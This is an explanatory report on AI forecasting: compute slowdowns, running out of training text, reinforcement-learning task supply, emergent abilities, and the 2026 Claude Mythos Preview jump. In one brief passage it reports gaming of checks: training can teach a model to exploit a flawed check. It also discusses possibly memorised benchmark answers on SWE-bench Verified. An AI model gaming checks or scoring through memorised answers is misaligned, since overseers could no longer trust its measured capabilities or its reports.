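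The paper based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. A 50 percent time horizon of one week would arrive about two years later than without the slowdown. A one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after growth slows.

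When the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. Flattening returns matter much more. If the signs of flattening are real and continue, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven.

The model assumes that software progress can't enter a self-sustaining acceleration. It also fits progress since 2024 poorly. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that time horizons began growing faster without a matching increase in the growth of compute. After two years at the faster rate, horizons are about ten times as long as the old trend would have made them, the equivalent of two extra years of ordinary progress. Reinforcement learning can't provide the same boost again, but it shows that a new method can temporarily improve capability faster than growth in compute would predict.

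The faster trend also makes the paper's dates outdated. If the best models had a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a working month in mid-2027. At 80 percent reliability, 80,000 Hours put the horizon at three hours in September 2026 and projected that it would reach about a month in 2028. On these trends, models would reach both milestones before compute growth slowed much, and the long delays would apply to harder milestones.

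### Why a slowdown gives timelines a long tail

Nobody knows how much further effective compute must grow to reach transformative AI. Each year of growth covers part of the possible range, so the faster effective compute grows, the more likely it is to reach the required level that year.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and ten powers of ten away, each power of ten carries a 10 percent chance. With growth of 1.1 powers of ten a year, every year adds 11 percentage points to the probability that transformative AI has arrived. If growth in compute and software slows after three years, around the end of 2029, as in the third case, each later year adds only 3.7 points. The chance that transformative AI arrives within the next year, given that it hasn't already, then drops from 14 percent at the start of the third year to about 5 percent at the start of the fourth.

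| Probability of arrival | Years without a slowdown | Years with a slowdown after three |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 14.5 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 18.5 |

The slowdown doesn't change the earliest dates for transformative AI, but it delays the latest by ten years. A forecast can therefore give a substantial chance of transformative AI before 2030 and still assign considerable probability to the 2040s. AI Futures Project expects its uncertainty to spread over more years if AI progress is slower than it forecast, because compute and the research workforce both grow more slowly later.

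80,000 Hours makes the same argument about artificial general intelligence. It estimates that progress that used to take two years would take three to five if compute growth fell to about 50 percent a year, and five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly. The worked example gives similar answers of 3.1 years if software progress is unaffected and 6 years if it slows in proportion.

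Some staff at AI companies used to describe their timelines as having two peaks, one during the rapid growth of computing and another much later. That is an exaggeration, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* also says. In the example above, the yearly chance falls to a low level and stays there instead of peaking again.

Faster progress has weakened this argument, because AI will advance further before compute growth slows. In the same example, three years of progress at the old pace give a 33 percent chance of arrival before the slowdown. The chance rises to 46 percent if progress is 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for all developers, and to 66 percent if it is twice as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic. Forecasts have also moved earlier. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, before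 most of the expected slowdown.

A long wait for transformative AI is still possible. In October 2026, after seeing most of the year's progress, 80,000 Hours gave only a 40 percent chance to transformative effects within the next few years. It gave 30 percent to a slower path that arrives before 2036 and 30 percent to everything else, but said these figures could easily move by 25 points. In its slowest scenario, AI becomes excellent at well-defined tasks but can't do the long, poorly defined work that most jobs involve. Rapid gains on coding benchmarks are weak evidence of how much compute that work would take. If it takes far more than the economy can supply by 2030, the wait could last decades.

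## Is AI running out of training data?

Developers will probably run short of new public text around 2028, but this is unlikely to stop AI from improving. They can train models on the same text repeatedly, rewrite it, and find ways for models to learn more from each word. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which needs practice tasks rather than more text. Tasks whose results can be checked reliably may be harder to supply than text. They are plentiful in coding and mathematics but rare in most other work, so a lack of data is more likely to delay the later milestones than the early ones.

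### Why bigger training runs need more text

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly:

*C = 6 × N × D*

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute (*C*, in FLOP) has to choose between giving the model more parameters (*N*) and training it on more tokens (*D*). Before 2022, most chose more parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

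*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found, from more than 400 trained models, that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute.

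Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is still the usual rule of thumb, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). At that ratio, the formula becomes:

*D = √(20 × C / 6)*

Four times the compute therefore needs twice the tokens. By this rule, a run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, needs about 41 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would need the whole stock by these dates:

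| Usable stock of text | Years after Grok 4 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 1.3 | Late 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.9 | Mid-2028 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.6 | Early 2030 |

A tenfold change in the estimated stock of training text moves the date it runs out by only 3.3 years, because demand doubles every year. New writing delays that date very little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year.

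The shortage could come earlier, since companies often train smaller models on more text than the rule suggests to make them cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 100 times the rule's ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers exceed that ratio by less when they train their largest models. Training those models at five times the ratio with the same compute would require √5, or about 2.2, times as much text and bring the shortage forward by about a year.

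### How the predicted dates have moved

Earlier forecasts were too pessimistic about the supply of high-quality text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at first predicted that developers would run out of such text, which includes books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. They estimated the stock at about 9 trillion words, or roughly 12 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more tokens than that in 2024.

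Their 2024 update counted any text good enough for training, allowed for repetition, and gave a median date of 2028 with a range from 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset the size of Llama 3's would reach 300 trillion tokens in spring 2027, early in that range.

Outsiders can't tell how close the leading companies are to running out of training data, because many don't disclose the size of their datasets. Progress has sped up since 2024, so any shortage has so far mattered less than the other sources of progress, though good text could still be running out.

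### Training on the same text again

The cheapest remedy is to use the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One large model went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model that went through 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for the value of repeated text:

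*effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))*

*U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. Three repeats make a text worth 3.7 times its size instead of 4, and fifteen make it worth 10.5 times instead of 16. No number of repeats can make it worth more than 16 times its size.

Larger models may benefit less from repeated text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same text and found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They also found that a second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as new text, and that at 20 tokens per parameter, repeated text fell to half the value of new text after about five passes.

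Too much repetition also made models worse. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could compare, a model trained on the same text repeatedly ended up worse than one trained on it once. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't represent this, because its number of effective tokens never falls as repeats increase.

Researchers also disagree about how well repeated data works for overtrained models, which matters because companies sell many of them. Chai and Xiong found that repeated data stays more useful when a model is trained on more tokens per parameter. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found the opposite in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. Chai and Xiong's result is probably more reliable, because they compared runs on repeated data directly with runs on new text, while Qin and colleagues inferred their result from a fitted formula.

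Chai and Xiong's results also give a rough idea of how much compute is useful for training on a fixed amount of text. With 500 million tokens, their fitted optimum was a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. That takes about 35 times the compute of a single pass with a model sized at 20 tokens per parameter, or two and a half years of compute growing fourfold a year. Muennighoff and colleagues, using 100 million tokens, got their lowest loss with about 7,000 times the single-pass compute, or more than six years of growth, though the last of that compute had almost no effect on the loss. Both tests used far less text than a frontier model does. These years also can't simply be added to the 2028 date, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition.

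### When chips are plentiful and text is scarce

Better training methods can get more out of repeated text. Kim and colleagues asked how to train the best possible model on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary methods, models eventually overfitted, meaning they learned quirks of the training text and got worse at predicting new text.

The researchers then increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. With weight decay at up to 30 times the usual strength, bigger models kept improving. The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The average of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

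Ordinary training would need about five times as much text to match the best combination of these methods. Averaging the predictions of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one, but a single small model trained to imitate the eight kept 83 percent of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, these methods did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

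A fivefold saving in text would offset a little over two years of growth in demand. This estimate is optimistic because the fivefold figure assumes unlimited compute and comes from very small datasets. But the changes were simple, and developers had little reason to look for them while text was abundant. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies an alternative approach that adds a training phase before the model starts on ordinary text.

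### Filtering, images and private text

Filtering out bad text can reduce the amount of data a model needs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) describes a finding that models trained on better data do best with fewer tokens per parameter. But Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly when the original data was noisy. Adding computer code to the training text helped more, doubling the number of effective tokens even on tests of ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which careful selection helped about as much as 20 percent more data.

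In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. That would offset about a year and a half of growth in demand.

Closed social media platforms and messaging apps could add about as much time. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that these platforms and apps hold around two quadrillion tokens. But using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, much of the text is low quality, and no single company has access to all of it. Paying people to write isn't practical on this scale either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

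### Synthetic text

AI models can write text much more cheaply than people can. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on this text risks model collapse, in which successive generations of models lose some of the variety of human writing and their output becomes repetitive and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the risk.

Rewriting human text is safer than generating new text from scratch. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which training on rewritten web pages was about three times as fast, and another in which training on a mixture with about 30 percent rewritten text was five to ten times as fast.

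Their own results were less encouraging for large models. They used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite each document in up to 16 ways, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. At the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, rewriting documents was more useful than repeating them for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, but less useful above 190 million. Their formula predicts that rewriting would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

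That prediction is shaky because the largest model trained had only 600 million parameters. The model that rewrote the text was also weak by 2026 standards. A stronger one could add explanations or correct mistakes, and a large model might then learn something from the rewritten text that it did not learn from the original.

### Practice tasks as a source of data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts at a task, so developers can use compute to produce training data. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that developers might run out of human text by 2030 but would not necessarily run out of data, partly because of this kind of training. It also noted that reasoning models improved when developers used more compute for reinforcement learning, though that compute can't keep growing as fast as it did at first.

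Developers also need tasks of the right difficulty. Many methods compare several attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is:

*1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸*

Some reinforcement learning methods have a model attempt each task several times and train it on the differences in score between attempts. If each attempt is scored only as a success or a failure, a task provides no training signal when all the attempts succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99 percent when the model succeeds half the time, 34 percent when it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and 8 percent when it succeeds 1 percent of the time. Tasks therefore become less useful once the model usually succeeds at them, and developers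 have to keep finding harder ones.

Harder tasks are often longer, and longer tasks cost more to prepare. If a professional has to complete each new task once to show that it is possible, at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial, a one-hour task costs $150 and a month-long task about $25,000. Ten thousand month-long tasks would cost $250 million, about a fortieth of Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that spending may increase the supply of this kind of data more readily than the supply of human text. Finding enough experts and waiting for them to finish could be harder than paying them.

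Some companies are building virtual workplaces for AI systems to practise in. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes one kind as a virtual computer with an email inbox, a chat account, coding tools and a web browser. Employers are also trying to collect records of how their staff work.

AI could build some training tasks itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that coding assistants will help produce simulators, and with a good enough simulator, more compute directly yields more data. But models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which, like training tasks, need a check that measures the intended skill. If the check has a flaw, training can teach the model to exploit it instead. As of 2026, AI was probably better at varying existing tasks than at inventing good new ones.

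### Work that is hard to check

A computer can run a short set of tests on a piece of code in a minute, which allows about 500,000 rounds of trying, checking and correcting in a year. If each check is a week-long experiment, the limit is 52 rounds. Clinical trials take even longer. Epoch AI points out that any drug approved through the usual process by 2030 is already in development.

Many tasks also have no agreed answer to check against. A computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. People can judge such work, but their judgements are slower, more expensive and less consistent than automated checks.

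Cunningham and colleagues expect the same contrast within AI research. Developers can cheaply check whether a change makes a model run faster, but testing a new model design is expensive. AI could therefore progress quickly on some parts of research while people still do others. METR found that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement, which fits this pattern.

Data for the harder work may have to come from doing it. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, each task produces data that helps AI do that task, so workers in effect train their own replacements. Automation can be fast at first, especially if data from one task helps with others, but the last tasks take a long time. If the amount of capital stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time:

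*share of tasks left to people ∝ t^(−k)*

If *k* is 1, a share that reached 50 percent after 5 years would still be 25 percent after 10 and 12.5 percent after 20. If it halved every five years instead, it would be about 6 percent after 20 years. These numbers are illustrative, and growing investment in chips would speed up the process. But in this model, AI could automate half of all tasks quickly and still take decades to automate most of the rest.

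### Can better algorithms make up for missing data?

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data is the true limit, because compute grows exponentially while web text grows roughly linearly. It treats compute as effectively unlimited in the long run, which is hard to accept given shortages of chips and power. But it names areas where data is already scarce, including medical text, high-quality code and languages other than English.

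Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposing view, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. On this view, most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data, so a fixed stock of text becomes more valuable every year.

With training compute growing fourfold a year, demand for tokens roughly doubles, so developers need to get about twice as much out of each token every year to keep up. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that is more than enough as long as the whole gain comes from needing less text. If half of the gain comes from needing smaller models instead, each token becomes worth about 1.7 times as much (√3) each year, and the shortage grows by only about 15 percent a year.

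Newer evidence is mixed on whether better algorithms can make up for limited data. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that developers could train models on much less text once they have a reason to try. But Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress depended on larger training runs, which also used more data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress came from better data. If so, past gains are weaker evidence that algorithms can replace data. Cunningham and colleagues add that filtering data is probably a one-time gain.

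A shortage of text alone would probably delay transformative AI by a few years at most. Suppose again that it needs four powers of ten more effective compute than the best models of December 2026 had. Compute grows by 0.6 powers of ten a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.5, and text runs short in mid-2028:

| What happens after mid-2028 | Growth of effective compute | Total years |
|---|---|---|
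| Developers find enough data | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Extra training compute is half as useful | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Extra training compute adds nothing | 0.5 | 6.2 |

The delay is less than a year in the middle case and about two and a half years in the worst one. A shortage of good practice tasks could matter more, but its effect depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder mostly needs skills that a computer can check, so developers can keep producing data for it, but transformative AI may need skills that AI can learn only from slow experiments or expert judgement. How long this would delay transformative AI depends mainly on how well skills from coding and mathematics carry over to other work. AI that is very good at research could also find ways to learn from far fewer examples, so the shortage would matter much less.

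## Do capabilities arrive in sudden jumps as models are scaled up?

Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but a model's overall capability is rarely far above the trend. The best-known recent exception, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was about six months ahead of the trend on the company's own index, but only one or two months ahead on the public index. Gradual gains can still change what AI is useful for within months. In mathematics, AI went from solving minor open problems to settling famous ones in less than a year.

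### What a jump does to a timeline

People use "jump" to mean a sharp rise in the score on one task, a new model that beats the trend on many tasks, or a lasting increase in the pace of progress.

A jump on one task brings transformative AI closer only if poor performance on that task was limiting progress. Suddenly learning to multiply long numbers changes little, because computers could already do that, but a model that suddenly learned to judge which experiments are worth running could take over much of what people still do in AI research.

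A model that beats the trend can look like the start of faster progress. The table gives the wait, in years, for milestones that were one, four and ten years away at the old pace:

| What happens | 1 year away | 4 years away | 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model gains an extra half-year of progress, then the old pace resumes | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| The pace doubles for one year | 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
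| The pace doubles for good | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

The nearest milestone arrives after six months in all three cases, so forecasters can't tell the cases apart until later. The first row also assumes that later models keep the lead. If a developer only spent next year's computing budget early, later models will fall back to the old trend and distant milestones won't arrive any sooner.

Progress has sped up at least once in recent years. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. AP (2026) reported in November that METR had found that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which may be a second speedup.

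### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues, popularized the idea that scaling brings sudden new abilities. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP.

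Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that harsh scoring had created most of the jumps. The arithmetic test gave credit only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability *p⁵*. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the probability of a correct answer rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent.

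When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests were found with only two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made image models appear to gain sudden abilities by scoring them more harshly.

However, a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so users often care about the all-or-nothing metric. The critique shows that researchers could have predicted many of these jumps if they had measured partial success, but the practical change may still have been sudden.

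Later work suggests some thresholds are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss in predicting text instead of by their size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on other tests, whether they had 1.5 billion parameters or 32 billion. On exam questions and school mathematics, they did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and improved steadily from there. The threshold remained when the researchers used smoother metrics. The 2.2 figure applies only to those models, because loss also depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

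Researchers can sometimes predict the threshold at which an ability appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task in question. The ability then appeared in weaker models than usual, and training on more examples lowered the threshold further. They used this trend to estimate where the threshold would lie without the extra training. In some cases, this correctly predicted success for models trained with up to four times as much compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so the method gives roughly a year's warning when it works.

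### Small gains in reliability

Long tasks have the same all-or-nothing character as long sums. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the whole task, then:

*probability of success = pⁿ*

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
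| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but the model would go from usually failing a hundred-step task to usually succeeding.

In this model, halving an AI's error rate per step doubles the number of steps it can complete half the time. If time horizons double every four months, then error rates halve over the same period. Suppose an AI starts with an error rate of 2.5 percent per step. It completes a hundred-step task 8 percent of the time at first, 28 percent after four months, 53 percent after eight and 73 percent after a year. A company that needed better than even odds would have no use for the AI at first but good reason to use it after eight months, even though the AI had improved at a constant rate.

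An agent can also become more reliable by checking its work. If it makes an error on 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, 0.1 percent of steps still contain an error, and its success rate on hundred-step tasks rises from 37 to 90 percent. A new skill like this could produce a real jump in performance on many long tasks.

Real tasks don't fit the formula so neatly. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the model had the same small chance of making a mistake at each step, most tasks would have given mixed results. The tasks it always failed probably contained something it couldn't do at all, so fewer mistakes on other steps wouldn't have helped. Different tasks also become possible at different times, so the share of all work that AI can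 do should rise more smoothly than success on any one task.

Progress on real work may also lag well behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80 percent time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for internal work with horizons estimated from the same models' capability scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Naam extrapolated the estimated horizons because METR had not measured these models directly. This could account for some of the gap, but a ratio above 30 is hard to explain by extrapolation alone. The gap suggests that AI can reach a threshold on tidy tasks long before it does on ordinary ones.

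### Claude Mythos Preview

Evidence available in August 2025 suggested that bigger training runs didn't bring big jumps in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought it plausible that models would have an eight-hour time horizon by then, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt also saw no very large jumps, even though several training runs had been much larger than GPT-4's.

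Anthropic's Mythos Preview looked like a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The *System Card* (2026), the technical document that came with it, describes "a striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the company's index, AECI, rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview. That increase took two months, but would have taken six at the earlier pace of nearly 16 points a year.

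The title's larger figure comes from fitting a line with a bend in it. Anthropic tried two places for the bend:

| Where the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Two months at 4.28 times the old pace equal 8.6 months of ordinary progress. But with the bend at Opus 4.6, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so six months of progress in two months is the safer estimate.

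METR tested an early version of the model and put its 50 percent time horizon at 16 hours or more. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, so METR gave no precise figure above 16 hours. Outsiders have estimated the horizon by converting AECI scores, but such conversions settle little, since Todd got about 40 hours and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* got 87. Even for models within METR's range, estimates depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives would shorten recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and lengthen their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

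### Why was it so far above the trend?

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. Todd infers that it was about five times as large as Anthropic's earlier models because it cost about five times as much to use. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that nobody should be surprised when a larger model beats a trend set by smaller ones, since it benefits from both its size and the usual improvements in method.

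It is less clear that Anthropic used an unusual amount of training compute. Greenblatt guessed that the run used about 10²⁷ FLOP, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. The run could still have been a big step for Anthropic if its earlier models were smaller than its rivals'.

The choice of benchmarks also exaggerated the jump. Anthropic's chart compared Mythos Preview only with the company's own models. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that it would have scored between 160.4 and 161.5 on the public index, one to two months ahead of the trend for all developers, though it could have been anywhere from a month behind to four and a half months ahead. By this measure, much of the jump was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 16 days after the Mythos announcement.

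Memorised answers may have raised some scores. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead, by about ten months, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious flaws in 82, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. A model that failed only those 82 would score about 84 percent. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed problems, which is hard to do without having seen the expected answers. Anthropic checked for memorisation and concluded that it wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

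In cybersecurity, the jump was larger and better documented. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three (1 to 5). A few weeks earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had found a lead of less than a month. Epoch AI explains that early comparisons often used a weaker version of the model, or tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

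The last explanation is better research. Anthropic interviewed the staff responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to research people did without much help from AI. It didn't publish the details, but Todd's arithmetic supports the conclusion. If AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast, far short of the threefold speedup needed to make six months of progress in two months.

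Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are a fluke, catching up and an unusually large training run. The public index and the model's price both fit that view. Mythos Preview was a real jump in some skills, but it was weak evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

### What later models showed

The first models released after Mythos Preview didn't surpass it. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was about 1 point above Anthropic's old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. In late May, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 hadn't surpassed Mythos Preview. Opus models are in a smaller size class, so these results mainly support the view that size explained much of the jump.

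Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and on the public index it was almost exactly on the trend for all developers:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Public ECI | Score predicted by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 |

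No model in Epoch AI's data had passed Fable 5 by mid-August. The July scores are within the range Epoch AI expected, so they don't show that progress had slowed, but they also don't fit the pace of progress having tripled or quadrupled in April. Anthropic also described the next restricted model, Mythos 5, as "on the expected trendline of improvement" in automated AI research.

The internal models in METR's autumn assessment show a different pattern. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the scores fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This is an informal fit to a few points. If it is right, the change in pace matters more than the jump. The faster pace would cut a four-year wait to about two and a half years, whereas a jump worth half a year of progress would cut it only to three and a half.

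### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how fast a field can change once AI is good enough. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls how each year's models compared:

- In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.
- In 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition.
- In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
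- In early 2026 they solved some open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried.
- In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

The output of mathematics changed more abruptly than the models did. As late as August, Cunningham and Rush found only weak evidence that mathematicians' lists of open problems were shrinking faster. By November, OpenAI had published hundreds of results, and that month AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years after Riemann posed it. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes how Anthropic then released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field.

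The way errors accumulate over long tasks helps to explain this. One false step invalidates a proof, so models that were nearly reliable enough produced almost nothing of value. Once they were reliable enough, a company could run many copies on thousands of problems at once.

Patel expects AI research to follow. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that although AI is automating proof, there is little evidence it can ask powerful questions or found new branches of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and argues that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company values any change that makes training cheaper or models better, even if nobody understands why it works. Testing thousands of small ideas would therefore be far more useful in AI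 research.

Patel also argues that many advances in AI combined existing ideas. Researchers knew about attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, before the 2017 paper that introduced the design. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that has read everything and never tires should be good at finding such combinations.

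Some parts of AI research are already changing at a similar speed. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The comparison is weakest where checking results takes time and chips, since a new training method may work in small tests and still fail at full size. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires judgement.

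AI could therefore take over code optimisation and small experiments about as quickly as it took over proofs, while the way researchers choose and test big ideas changes more slowly. How quickly mathematics changed is also weak evidence of when a similar change would come in AI research. Observers who looked only at published results in 2025 would have had almost no warning of the change in mathematics, but those who tracked competition scores would have had at least a year's warning.

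### How often do technologies jump?

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. The research group AI Impacts examined almost forty trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the superconductors of 1987.

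AI Impacts had chosen some of the trends because people suspected a jump, so the true rate is probably lower. Its studies of AI also found smaller jumps than many people expected. The largest jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 was worth about four years of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning, brought less than ten years of progress at once.

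Some of the ten largest jumps came from a new physical principle, as with nuclear weapons. Others came from unusually high spending. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was so much bigger than earlier ships that nobody built a longer one for about forty years. It was far ahead of the trend in ship size but didn't speed up later progress. A developer that trained a model many times larger than its rivals' could also get ahead of the trend without speeding up later progress, though chip supplies and budgets rule out a forty-year lead.

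By historical standards, a jump worth decades of AI progress is very unlikely in any given year. But AI is now progressing so fast that a much smaller jump would matter. At the recent pace, one extra year of progress makes time horizons about ten times as long, for example extending them from a day of work to two weeks.

### Models that the public can't see

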